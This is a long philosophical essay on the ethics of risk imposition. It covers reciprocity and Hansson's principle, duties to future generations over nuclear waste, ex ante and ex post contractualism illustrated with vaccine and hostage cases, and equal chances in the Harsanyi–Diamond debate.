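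The company's failure to share the risk does not by itself make it wrong to run the taxis. Suppose that a city's human taxi drivers kill ten people in other cars each year, and that a driverless fleet making the same trips would kill two. The human drivers share the danger of a collision, unlike the company, but the people in the other cars would surely prefer the driverless fleet. If a theory prohibited the fleet for lack of reciprocity, following that theory would result in eight more deaths among them each year.

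Bhargava and Berkey go further, arguing that once driverless vehicles are as available, affordable and useful as ordinary cars, and impose less risk on others, it will be wrong for people to drive themselves. Choosing an ordinary car would then be like choosing to drive drunk. The argument depends on whether those conditions hold, and they offer only reasons for optimism about safety, such as the estimate that human error causes at least 90 percent of crashes. Automation might prevent a smaller share, because driverless vehicles can make mistakes that a person would not.

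A fleet of autonomous taxis that reduces total risk might still distribute it unfairly. The company's paying customers are the passengers, so it has an incentive to program its taxis to protect them even when this puts cyclists at greater risk. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that firms should refuse to satisfy some of their customers' preferences about vehicle design, even if this lowers profits, but expresses scepticism that they will. A human taxi driver also has reason to protect himself and his passenger first. But the company makes its choice in advance and for every taxi, so a city can require it to disclose and change the program before anyone is hurt.

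### Why equal danger matters less than it seems

A fire engine weighs several times as much as a family car and poses a far greater danger to the car than the car poses to it. Everyone accepts that the fire service may still use the road. It protects the people it endangers, and it could not do so in small cars.

Equal danger is therefore not necessary to justify driving, and the example of the neighbours who fire rifles over each other's gardens shows that it is not sufficient to justify imposing a risk either. It matters more that the people exposed to traffic benefit from it, that drivers do not impose much more risk than their purposes require, and that nobody makes themselves safer by shifting danger onto others. The heavy pickup is objectionable mainly because it fails the last two conditions, and a lack of reciprocity is a good sign that one of them is not being met.

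Reciprocity is also evidence about how the benefits of risk-taking are distributed. When people take the same risk for the same purpose, each can judge from her own case what the others gain, and their gains are unlikely to be very unequal. A driver who insists on being allowed to drive at 50 kilometres an hour can hardly call it unreasonable for others to want the same. When the danger goes mostly one way, as it does between a driver and a child, anyone defending the risk has to show separately that the exposed person benefits and that her share is fair.

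Driving is also easier to justify than many risks for two other reasons. People have driven for over a century, so governments can count the deaths, compare countries and change rules that work badly. Each crash also usually kills only a few people, whereas a correlated risk, which strikes all exposed people together or spares them all, might leave no one to learn from the first accident.

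## Indirect and chain reciprocity

Two drivers on the same road endanger each other, but a person often bears a risk from one source and gets the compensating benefit from another. In the example that led Hansson to his fourth rule, two factories each pollute a neighbour who uses only the other's product.

Suppose one factory makes paint and another makes batteries. A woman lives beside the paint factory and a man lives beside the battery factory. Each breathes the nearby factory's fumes so that people like the other can have what it makes. This is indirect reciprocity, in which the return for bearing a risk comes from someone other than the person who imposed it. Chain reciprocity is indirect reciprocity that runs through a sequence of people, each giving to the next.

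The woman pays for her batteries, so her return is less than their full usefulness to her. Suppose they cost her $40 a year, clean production would raise that to $60, and she would still buy them. The permission to pollute then saves her $20 a year, which she should weigh against the fumes from the paint factory. If the battery factory's owner keeps the $20 as extra profit, the woman gets no return.

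### Three workshops

A chain of risks can justify each risk in it even if no two people impose risks on each other. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each own a workshop. Ann's workshop is next to Ben's house, Ben's is next to Carla's house, and Carla's is next to Ann's house. The fumes from each workshop impose a one-in-a-million annual risk of death on the person next door. Each owner values the income from their workshop as much as a three-in-a-million reduction in their own annual risk of death.

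No two of them impose risks on each other. Ann endangers Ben, for example, but he doesn't endanger her. Yet each gains 3 and loses 1, measured in millionths of a yearly risk of death. Ben puts up with Ann's fumes, and in return Carla puts up with his.

Now suppose that Ben loses his customers and has to close.

| Situation | Ann | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three workshops run | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
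| Ben's workshop closes | +2 | −1 | +3 | +4 |
| Ann's closes too | −1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| All three close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's closes, and Ann and Carla each give him 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +4 |

*Net gain to each person, in millionths of a yearly risk of death.*

After Ben closes, he still breathes Ann's fumes but gets no benefit in return, so Ann has lost her justification for exposing him. Carla may still expose Ann, who gains from the arrangement. Someone who only adds up harms and benefits would let both Ann and Carla carry on, because the total benefit still exceeds the total harm.

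If Ann closes her workshop to spare Ben, she loses her income and still breathes Carla's fumes, so Carla loses her justification too. Once Carla closes, nobody is in danger, but nobody earns anything. Ann and Carla could instead stay open and each give Ben a payment worth 1 from their gains, which would leave all three better off than if every workshop closed.

### What makes a chain good enough

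A chain of reciprocity has to benefit everyone exposed to its risks. Suppose Dev rents a room above Ann's workshop and breathes the same fumes as Ben, but has no workshop of his own. Dev bears the risk and gains nothing, however much the three owners benefit. People who never drive or never use AI are in the same position, unless they benefit from traffic or AI in some other way.

The returns must also be of comparable size. If Ben's income were worth only 1.1, he would come out ahead by 0.1 while Ann and Carla each gained 2. He would then have the same complaint as the lower class in Hansson's two-class society.

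Finally, the chain has to be reliable. If Ben must breathe the fumes now for a return worth 3 that may never arrive, he can expect to gain only if the chance of getting it is better than one in three. Barry (1980) argues more generally in *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?* that a person can help someone simply to do them good, but if her reason is that one good turn deserves another, she needs grounds for thinking that the other person accepts this principle and will act on it.

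A long chain can still be reliable. Barry observes that a firm generally has little more reason to fear default on a foreign contract than on a domestic one, although no world government enforces the foreign contract. Similarly, the woman beside the paint factory can count on finding batteries in the shops without knowing who makes them.

He also argues that the duty of fair play, which requires people to do their part in a mutually beneficial practice, applies only once the practice exists and gives people no reason to create one. Similarly, a company cannot justify emitting fumes today by describing an exchange of risks that would be fair if somebody set it up.

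### People who have nothing to give

Young children give little in return for what others do for them, but most will give something back later, usually to different people. A girl who breathes Ann's fumes at six may run a workshop herself at thirty. If she dies at ten, she never gets that return, though her prospects may have been good. Her parents owe her care before she gives anything back. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, uses parenthood as an example of a relationship that creates duties whether or not both sides recognise it.

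Severe disability is harder for a theory of reciprocity to handle, since some people will never be able to make a net contribution. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that a theory based on returning like for like "allows for the exclusion of those who cannot provide benefits for others". According to Lister, Allen Buchanan reached the same conclusion about what he called "justice as self-interested reciprocity". Under such a theory, a severely disabled person can hope for charity but has no claims of justice.

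Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, raises the objection through the case of someone with multiple disabilities from birth, who will give society less than she receives. He expects many people to deny both that society owes her care because of something she gave and that the amount it owes depends on what she can give back.

Lawrence Becker defended reciprocity against this kind of criticism in a 2005 article on disability. He held that a return must be fitting and proportionate. If what is proportionate depends partly on what a person can do, someone who can offer only a little may still do her full share, though this is less help to someone who can offer nothing.

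Lister therefore distinguishes being unable to reciprocate from being unwilling. He thinks people owe each other a fair division of what they produce together only if they can be reasonably sure that those who are able to reciprocate will do so. Someone who could contribute but refuses fails to treat others as equals, whereas a severely disabled person who contributes nothing shows no such disrespect and keeps her claim to a fair share. Lister accepts that his view leaves out beings wholly incapable of a sense of justice, though people would still have a duty of humanity not to make them suffer.

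These philosophers mainly discuss who may claim a share of society's wealth. Risk is different, because anyone exposed to danger for other people's benefit is already bearing a burden for them. Suppose a man who cannot work lives beside Ann's workshop. He makes nothing that she wants to buy, but he breathes her fumes, and she owes him a return for that. Hansson's principle protects him too, since it requires that he benefit from the practice whether or not he contributes to it.

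But Ann owes him something for the fumes only because he was already entitled to some security from them. Barry makes the same point about exchange in general, using the example of a thief who steals a bicycle and sells it back to its owner. The thief deserves no credit for charging a fair price. Fair exchange presupposes that people already have a right to what they exchange, so reciprocity cannot be the source of all their rights.

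### The distant poor

Barry's lecture is about what rich countries owe poor ones. He thinks reciprocity applies to international trade but requires little redistribution. Some bargains can violate it, as when a painter sells watercolours for $50 each to a dealer who resells them for $1,000. Banana producers, he reports, received about a tenth of the final price, so doubling what they received would have raised the price by only about 10 percent. But reciprocity gives no claim to people who have nothing to sell.

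He therefore adds a principle of equal rights to anything nobody has a special claim to, such as oil that happens to lie under one country. As a minimum, he proposed two taxes. A tax on extracting natural resources would benefit countries that have few of them, and an income tax on countries with more than about $4,000 per head would benefit those with $1,500 or less.

A poor fishing village may suffer from pollution by rich countries with which it does not trade. If there is no agreement about such pollution, Barry would say that the duty of fair play doesn't yet apply. On Hansson's principle, however, the lack of a shared practice counts against the polluters, because only a shared practice could justify exposing the villagers.

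### Reciprocity between generations

In *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, Gosseries (2009) distinguishes descending, ascending and double reciprocity. In the descending model, people owe something to the next generation because they received something from the previous one. They must pass on at least as much capital as they inherited, where capital includes machines, institutions, knowledge and the natural environment. Gosseries compares this to a notice asking visitors to a mountain hut to leave the hut as clean as they found it.

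Ascending reciprocity passes benefits from younger to older generations, as in a state pension scheme in which today's workers support the retired and expect the next generation to support them. The size of the pension depends on the number of workers per pensioner. If each worker pays 10 percent of a wage, three workers per pensioner fund a pension of 30 percent of a wage, but two fund only 20 percent. Bognár (2024), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to show how cooperation between generations can break down.

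In the double model, two generations exchange benefits directly. For example, parents might pay for their children's schooling, and the children might later pay for their parents' pensions. People born centuries from now can never support anyone alive today, so neither this model nor the ascending model covers them, though the descending model could.

It is not obvious, though, that receiving a benefit obliges anyone to give something back, let alone to somebody else. Gosseries suggests that a generation which passes nothing on takes advantage of the sacrifices of earlier generations, like a passenger who rides a railway without buying a ticket. This would not persuade Nozick, who denied that a man who enjoys his neighbours' broadcasts must take a turn broadcasting himself.

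If people must provide for their children because of what they owe their ancestors, they have duties to the dead. Gosseries thinks these duties make sense only if the dead exist in some morally relevant way. A government that based its policies on such duties would be taking sides on a metaphysical question that divides its citizens.

Changes in population cause another difficulty. A generation that passes on exactly what it inherited to twice as many people leaves each of them half as much.

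### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel is a harder case for the descending model. It contains plutonium-239, half of which remains after about 24,000 years, whereas a power station may run for sixty years. Burying the fuel deep underground can make the yearly risk to any one person very small. But later people will bear that risk without having used the electricity, and they cannot do anything for those who did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this imbalance of power as permanent, unlike those between people who are alive at the same time.

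Later people do benefit. They may inherit hospitals and universities that cheap electricity helped to build, and a cooler climate than they would have had if coal had supplied the power. But these benefits have to last as long as the danger.

Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that the people who use the electricity gain 3, each generation passes on 90 percent of the benefit it received, and every later generation bears a risk of 1. The tenth generation after the users still gains slightly, with a benefit of 1.05, but the eleventh gets only 0.94 and loses. If a generation is 25 years, the justification no longer holds after 275 years, when more than 99 percent of the plutonium is left.

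These assumptions may be too pessimistic. Much of the shorter-lived waste will have decayed by then, and wealth can grow from one generation to the next if people invest it well. But the chain is still unreliable, because nearly a thousand generations will pass before even half of the plutonium has decayed, and nobody can be confident that a benefit will survive that many links.

Gosseries's formulation of the descending model concerns only the total that each generation passes on. A generation could therefore leave dangerous waste as long as it left enough other capital to compensate. But the capital would go to the next generation as a whole, while the risk would fall on the people near the buried fuel. People who live near a proposed waste store today can negotiate or refuse, but someone farming above it in the year 5000 cannot, and may live in a poor country that inherited little besides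 the waste.

The model also has trouble explaining why the first generation in the chain would owe its successors anything, since it inherited nothing. Gosseries adds that every generation can be seen as the first with respect to the things it invents. The people who built the first nuclear power stations inherited physics and heavy industry, so they had debts of some kind. But if they had inherited nothing, then under the descending model they could have permissibly left their waste in a field, which can't be right.

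### Extending reciprocity or giving it up

Several philosophers have tried to extend reciprocity to people who will never meet. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* develops a model in which A gives to B, and B gives "back" to C. Gentile and Sacconi (2026) survey other attempts in *Justice Across Generations*. Joseph Heath describes a chain of cooperation between successive generations, while Anja Karnein thinks that earlier and later generations can contribute to the same long-term project. Christie Hartley starts from what citizens owe one another now. On this view, citizens who are committed to building a community of mutual respect, and who expect later people to inherit it, must consider how their actions will affect those people's ability to carry it on.

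Other philosophers give up reciprocity. David Heyd, whom Gentile and Sacconi also discuss, appeals to solidarity with later people. Reglitz, in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational justice*, argues that theories basing justice on existing social practices cannot account for some, if not all, duties to later generations, because the necessary practices do not exist between generations. Barry (1997), in *Sustainability and intergenerational justice*, starts from the fundamental equality of all people. He argues that nobody should be worse off because of circumstances for which they are not responsible, so it is unjust to leave later people a planet with fewer opportunities.

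One way to choose between these approaches is to imagine a case in which the supposed source of the duty is missing. Suppose engineers learn that a waste store will leak in 3,000 years and poison whoever lives there, and that they could seal it for a few hundred dollars. Their own ancestors left them nothing but ruins, and the people who would be poisoned will have no connection with the engineers' society. The engineers should surely still seal it. If so, they owe this duty to those future people because those people could be hurt, not because of a debt to the past or a shared project.

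Lister's own defence of reciprocity supports this conclusion. He makes the duty to share wealth fairly depend on reciprocity, but not the duties to refrain from murder and torture, or to save a drowning person when this requires little sacrifice. In those cases, more is at stake than the relationship between two people. More is also at stake when we expose someone to a serious risk of death.

A duty owed to people as such cannot forbid every risk to them, just as a right against exposure to risk cannot forbid everyday activities such as making toast. The duty still needs conditions under which people may expose others to danger, and most of Hansson's can still apply. Later people can benefit from a practice, and receive a fair share of its benefits, without giving anything back. But they cannot influence risks imposed before they were born. Some governments have appointed commissioners to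 speak for future generations, but future people can neither instruct nor dismiss them.

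## Advantage to each person: compared with what, and judged when

Hansson's principle requires a practice of risk-taking to work to the advantage of each person it endangers, whether or not she gives anything back. But his wording does not specify the baseline with which to compare her situation. It also leaves open whether to judge her advantage ex ante, by her prospects, or ex post, by how she ends up.

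### Better off than what?

In a hypothetical valley, people lived by catching salmon until a company dammed the river to make electricity and the salmon disappeared. Ines lives below the dam, uses the electricity, and would probably drown if the dam burst. In the table, her life with the dam is worth 60, allowing for that danger. All the values in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Value of Ines's life | Does the present dam leave her better off? |
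|---|---|---|
| Life outside society | 10 | Yes |
| Life before the dam | 65 | No |
| Life without the dam, if the company removed it now | 40 | Yes |
| Life with a stronger dam and a fish ladder | 75 | No |

Life outside society is too low a baseline to be very useful. Compared with it, nearly every practice is to each person's advantage, including the two-class society, and nobody is proposing that Ines live outside society.

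Life before the dam is a more natural comparison, and it takes account of the lost salmon. But it also counts unrelated changes as effects of a practice. If doctors learned to cure a common fatal disease after the company built the dam, Ines may be better off than people were before, even if the dam has only harmed her. Her daughter, who was born last year, had no life before the dam.

Comparing with life without the practice avoids both problems, and Nozick uses a baseline of this kind to define full compensation. But it can mean two things. If it means removing the dam now, the company benefits from having ruined the river, because Ines seems to gain more from the electricity when the company has left her fewer other ways of living. If it means that nobody ever built the dam, someone has to guess how the valley would have developed, which gets harder every decade. In his theory of fair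 trade, the philosopher Aaron James similarly measures countries' gains against autarky, a condition in which they do not trade. Risse and Wollner (2013), in *Critical Fairness in Practice*, doubt that autarky can set the benchmark for dividing those gains.

The best feasible alternative is the baseline that fits Ines's complaint, which is that the company could have built a stronger wall and a fish ladder for a few dollars a month on each bill. She doesn't object to the valley having electricity. Taken literally, however, this baseline is too demanding. The best arrangement for Ines might be a dam in the next valley and a free power line to her house, while the best arrangement for people in the next valley might be the reverse. An alternative should therefore count against a practice only if it would make the exposed person better off without burdening anyone else as heavily as the present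 arrangement burdens her. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes a similar condition from Cai, who thinks people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk.

With that restriction, the best feasible alternative suits a theory of fairness best, because we then compare what other people are doing to Ines with what they could do instead. But this comparison is not enough by itself. If the company has already taken every affordable precaution, a man who lives below the dam and uses no electricity cannot point to a better design. His complaint is that he gains nothing from the dam, and to assess it we have to compare his life with what it would be if nobody had built one. Each exposed person's life must therefore also be better than it would be without the practice.

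### How much activity counts as one practice

A toy manufacturer who uses lead paint might say that the children who chew his toys benefit from modern technology, which has given them vaccines and clean water. If all of technology is one practice, he may be right that each child gains from it, and almost any risk will meet the requirement that each person benefit. But if each act is a separate practice, almost no risk will meet it, and a stranger's car trip is again forbidden because it doesn't benefit the people he drives past.

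One test is whether people could remove the risky part and keep the benefits. Countries that banned leaded petrol kept their cars, so nobody could justify the lead by pointing to the benefits of driving. By contrast, a refinery that makes heating oil and jet fuel from the same crude may be unable to produce one without the other, so it would be reasonable to assess them together.

This test gives absurd results when applied to single instances. If a city has a hundred bakeries, each with a small risk of fire, any one could close and there would still be plenty of bread, but residents would lose a great deal if every bakery closed. The test should therefore apply to kinds of activity that a workable rule could single out. A city can ban wood-fired ovens in timber buildings, but it cannot ban whichever bakery is superfluous. Nor can it easily ban pleasure drives, so they should be judged together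 with the rest of traffic.

Almost any risk can be removed if people give up enough, so the test also needs a view about which sacrifices are worth making, and that leads back to the best feasible alternative as the baseline. Anyone who says that the manufacturer could use other paint is describing such an alternative, modern technology without lead paint on toys. Children would be better off under it, however large a practice the manufacturer claims to belong to. The choice of unit therefore matters much less with this baseline than with the others, which is another reason to prefer it.

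We can assess some risks only by looking at a whole practice. Smog from 100,000 wood stoves may kill people in a city, even though no single stove adds a measurable amount. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a reply to James, describes systemic risks as the product of connected acts, each of which is a negligible cause and not wrong in itself. James thinks such risks have a moral significance of their own, which we would miss if we examined each stove separately. On his view, the people who together create the risk must take reasonably available precautions, so that each person exposed to it can expect to gain more than she loses.

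### Contractualism and its two forms

James's condition is ex ante, since it concerns what people can expect. He is one of several philosophers who defend an ex ante view within contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

People can reject a principle only on their own behalf, and a contractualist may not add their complaints together. People also cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. If killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort, a utilitarian might have to approve. A contractualist would object, because Bob's complaint is far stronger than that of each other person, taken one at a time.

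The strength of Bob's complaint is less clear if he faces only a chance of death. Ex ante contractualists, including James, Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar, discount the harm by its improbability. Ex post contractualists give full weight to the complaint of whoever will be harmed, even if nobody yet knows who that is. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, but Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon changed his mind and credited an early version of Frick's article.

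Suppose a disease is about to leave each of ten million children with one paralysed leg. A vaccine would prevent this but kill one child in a million, and nobody can tell which children will die. Ex ante, each child exchanges certain paralysis for a tiny chance of death, so none has a reason to object. Ex post, about ten children will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have, so an ex post contractualist has to withhold the vaccine.

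Frick's main argument for the ex ante view begins with a single child. In his version, the disease is fatal, and doctors must choose between two vaccines. One is certain to save her but will paralyse one of her legs. The other has a 99.9 percent chance of saving her unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of failing. Rüger assumes, for illustration, that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for her, and the safe one 8, so anyone who cared only about her would choose the risky one.

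If there are a million such children, the same reasoning applies to each of them. About a thousand will die, but the doctors can honestly tell every family that they chose what was best for that child. The argument is hard to resist, because an ex post contractualist would have to overrule all the parents for the sake of children whom nobody can identify in advance.

### When someone knows who will die

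Frick then considers a vaccine that saves 999,000 of the children unharmed but is useless for 1,000 whose names the doctors know. It leads to about as many deaths as the risky vaccine, but these 1,000 children have no chance of benefiting. On the ex ante view, their complaint is therefore very strong, and the doctors should use the safe vaccine. With that vaccine, every child loses a leg but survives.

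Rüger adds a vaccine that is also certain to fail for exactly 1,000 children. The doctors have tested everyone, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of which children it will fail.

| Alternative to the safe vaccine | Deaths | Ex ante verdict | Ex post verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of failing for each child | About 1,000 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Certain to fail for 1,000 known children | 1,000 | Impermissible | Impermissible |
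| Certain to fail for 1,000 children nobody can identify | 1,000 | Permissible | Impermissible |

Rüger thinks that losing a database cannot make a vaccine permissible. To support this, he imagines that a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and you must choose whether he shoots at one box or at the other 25. The one box is ordinary glass, so the person inside would die. The other 25 have thicker glass, which would stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the people inside, reducing the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists of both kinds will tell you to spare her.

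If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 with the single shot and 9.52 with the 25 shots. Ex ante contractualism therefore implies that you should let the villain kill someone, and Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should change what you should do.

A defender of the ex ante view can reply that if the hostages cared only about their expected well-being, all 26 would ask for the single shot. Sparing the person in the ordinary box would then override a unanimous request. If everyone could see Zeta, however, she would certainly refuse. What people know affects what others can justify to them, so it matters whether the box is glass.

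A problem with this reply is that if ignorance makes a risk easier to justify, a company has a reason not to find out whom its fumes would kill. Frick partly avoids this problem by permitting doctors to use a vaccine without identifying the children who would die only if there are justifiable limits on what the doctors can spend to find out. Outside philosophers' examples, knowing who is vulnerable usually also makes it possible to protect them, for instance by not giving them the vaccine. A fairness theory that judges people's prospects should therefore include a duty to investigate those prospects.

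Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by the risk given what people know. The children in Rüger's case would then have a full complaint, since their genes determine that the vaccine will fail. But if physical laws determine every outcome in advance, as Hurd supposed, each child in the first row of the table is either certain to die or certain to live, and Steuwer's view gives the same answers as the ex post view. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

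### Does one death always decide?

James objects that under ex post contractualism, "complaints of death will always carry the day". Even if a million people would each lose a great deal without aviation, none of them would lose as much as the one person whom falling debris kills. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) criticizes contractualism more broadly. She finds that many contractualist principles reduce to adding up harms and benefits by another name, and thinks the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

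Endörfer defends the ex post view by limiting it. He gives full weight to a harm only if it is foreseeable, by which he means that at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. In the simplest case, he puts the threshold where each of *n* people faces a probability of roughly 1/*n*. If their risks are independent, however, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is only about 63 percent at that threshold.

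The limit makes the verdict depend on what counts as one practice. If a flight route has a 5 percent chance of ever killing someone on the ground, no death is foreseeable, and the route may be permissible. A hundred such routes, if independent, together have a 99 percent chance of killing someone, so aviation as a whole may be impermissible. An ex post contractualist therefore needs a solution to the problem of units even more than Hansson does.

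Endörfer thinks preventing other deaths can still outweigh a foreseeable death. James had argued that ambulances may ignore traffic rules because each person might need one. Endörfer replies that it also matters whether ambulances save more people than they run over. If they save two people for each one they kill, he thinks an ex post contractualist can let the second life break the tie. When nothing comparable to a death is at stake on the other side, he accepts that the practice should stop, and he writes that perhaps planes should not fly over homes.

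That reform would be tolerable, but nothing in his defence makes the first vaccine permissible, since it would save the use of each child's leg rather than her life. An ex post contractualist would still have to let ten million children lose the use of a leg because vaccinating them would kill about ten, even though every child would have better prospects with the vaccine.

### Fifty cents for an arm

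Everyone gains ex ante from the first vaccine, but ex ante contractualism does not always require that everyone gain. Kumar imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. In Endörfer's version of the case, ten million people like Jeb each face a one-in-a-million risk that debris will severely injure them, and Jeb loses an arm. An ex ante contractualist permits air travel because Jeb's complaint about so small a risk is weaker than a passenger's complaint about having to stay at home. James's and Hansson's conditions are stricter because they require that Jeb also have something to gain.

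Kumar thinks that a justifiable principle for aviation would require airlines to take care and compensate people like Jeb, but Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims deserve compensation once they are hurt. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. The airlines could pay that amount to each victim, or they could pay all ten million people fifty cents in advance and nothing later. Either way, the airlines expect to pay $5 million, and each person's expected compensation is fifty cents. If only prospects matter, a risk-neutral person has no reason to reject the advance payment, but it would be callous to tell Jeb in hospital that the fifty cents was his compensation.

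One reply is that people have a general duty to help Jeb when they can do so cheaply. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only an ambulance and emergency care, the treatment of Jeb is still callous. If it amounts to $500,000, an ex post contractualist can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it is less restrictive. But it would lose that advantage only for injuries that money can compensate for. It would keep it in the vaccine case, because no amount of help can make up for a child's death.

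Another reply is that people are risk-averse and would prefer insurance to fifty cents. This is plausible, since $500,000 matters much more to a farmer who has lost an arm than fifty cents does to one who hasn't. Endörfer answers that the airlines could raise the advance payment until people preferred it to insurance. For a one-in-a-million risk, $5 might be enough. That would cost the airlines $50 million, which they could recover from millions of passengers who would each barely notice.

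His objection shows that ex ante contractualism cannot settle both whether an activity is permissible and what its victims should get. The objection is weaker against the view as a test of permissibility alone. Someone may use people's prospects to judge whether planes may fly over Jeb's farm, and then appeal to a residual obligation, such as Hansson and Peterson's duty of compensation, to explain why the airlines must pay for his arm. The two positions are consistent, but she needs an independent argument for the obligation.

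### Catastrophic risks

Both forms of contractualism have trouble with small risks of disaster. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research that would reduce a country's risk of a fatal AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. Because the country has 100 million people, the research would prevent fifty deaths in expectation.

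Ex ante, Arthur should treat the patients. Each of them faces nearly certain death without his help, while each citizen can complain only about an additional risk of one in two million.

The ex post verdict depends on whether the citizens' risks are correlated. If the risks were independent, the research would save about fifty people, and a theory that let numbers break ties would favour it. But in an AI catastrophe of this kind, either everyone dies or nobody does, so the research could not save just fifty. Curran therefore gives each of the 100 million citizens a complaint of death discounted by 99.99995 percent, which is far too weak to compete with a patient's.

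Some theorists allow us to add complaints together if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest complaint on the other side. Curran tests for relevance by considering what sacrifice a person would be morally required to make for someone else. A man who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road should cross to help, despite a very small risk that a car will kill him. Curran argues that if he may not put avoiding such a risk ahead of saving the child's life, complaints about tiny risks are not relevant to a complaint about nearly certain death.

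A theorist could first judge which complaints are relevant as if each death were certain, and discount for probability only after adding the complaints up. This method would favor the research. But it would also forbid airlines to shorten their routes by flying over an island with a single inhabitant, however small his risk, because the passengers' convenience would be irrelevant when compared with his death.

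In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that we should prioritize improving the very distant future. The title of Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* suggests that contractualism instead favors the Against Malaria Foundation. By contrast, Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues against the most popular versions of both the ex ante and ex post views. He thinks people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to very many people. Curran too acknowledges that her argument might count against these moral theories rather than against reducing catastrophic risks.

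Arthur is deciding whom to help, and a duty not to endanger people may be stricter than a duty to protect them. But the same discounting causes trouble when someone imposes the risk. A company might expose each of 100 million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death for a modest benefit to its customers. If the risks are independent, about a hundred people will die, and an ex post contractualist will forbid the activity. If a single accident would kill everyone, each complaint shrinks to a millionth of its full strength, and an ex post contractualist who uses Curran's method may have to permit the activity. The company could then make its activity permissible by redesigning it so that any failure would kill all 100 million people.

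That conclusion can't be right. A contractualist can say that each person would have more to complain about in the second case, because she would lose her family and everything she had worked for as well as her life. This is a good reason to give her complaint more weight, but hardly a million times more. It seems better to admit that the destruction of a whole society is bad in a way that no comparison of individual complaints captures, and to add a separate restriction on risking it.

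Objecting to a large risk of catastrophe does not require such a restriction. If an activity gave everyone a one-in-ten chance of dying, each person would have a very strong complaint, whether or not the others would die with her.

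## Equal chances and what they do not settle

Contractualists ask how strongly each person can object to a risk. Ex ante egalitarians instead compare people's chances of harm, and hold that a distribution of risk is fair when those chances are equal. Their view helps explain why people hesitate to send one repairman into the machine room with a 0.9 probability of dying, since he would bear nearly all the danger. It is less helpful when everyone is in equal danger.

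Suppose only Ann and Tom are in danger. An official who cannot guarantee saving both has three options, two of which depend on a fair coin.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Ann's chance of dying | Tom's chance of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann dies | Ann dies | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| B | Ann dies | Tom dies | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| C | Both die | Nobody dies | 50% | 50% | 1 |

B and C both give Ann and Tom equal chances. Only C also gives them equal outcomes, because they live or die together, but under C there is a 50% chance that both die.

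Real hazards can resemble each of these options. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, takes his examples from food safety. A contaminated food may kill mainly the elderly, much as only Ann dies in A. It may instead cause scattered deaths across the whole population, which is closer to B, or carry a small chance of an outbreak that kills many people at once, as in C. A government that cannot afford to regulate every food has to decide which pattern is worst, and Bovens shows that the answer depends on what the government wants to reduce.

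| What the official wants to reduce | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people's chances | B and C | A |
| Differences between how people end up | C | A and B |
| The chance of a catastrophe | A and B | C |
| Each person's uncertainty about their own fate | A | B and C |

*How an official with only one of Bovens's four concerns would rank the options.*

The last concern seems inhumane here, since Ann escapes uncertainty only by being certain to die, but Bovens points out that it makes sense in other cases. If three people apply for two places, a reliable test more or less settles in advance who will get in, while a test that leaves a lot to chance makes their prospects more equal. The reliable test is clearly better. Equal chances are therefore attractive only when people have equal claims, as Ann and Tom do.

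### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that seems to rule out a preference for equal chances. He assumed that each person ranks prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He also assumed that an official who chooses for them does the same, and that she prefers whatever they all prefer. It follows that she must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If survival is worth 1 to Ann and 1 to Tom, and the official gives them equal weight, the expected sum is 1 under all three options, so she must be indifferent between them.

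Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that a utilitarian of this kind is indifferent between A and B, although B is fairer because it gives Ann a chance. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) accommodates his objection by proposing a planner who makes random choices.

Diamond's objection conflicts with one of Harsanyi's assumptions, the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that someone who is indifferent between two outcomes must also be indifferent between either one and a coin toss to decide between them. The official has no reason to favour either person, so she is indifferent between Ann's certain death and Tom's. Since B is a coin toss between those two outcomes, anyone who thinks B is better than A seems to have to reject the axiom, at least for decisions on behalf of others.

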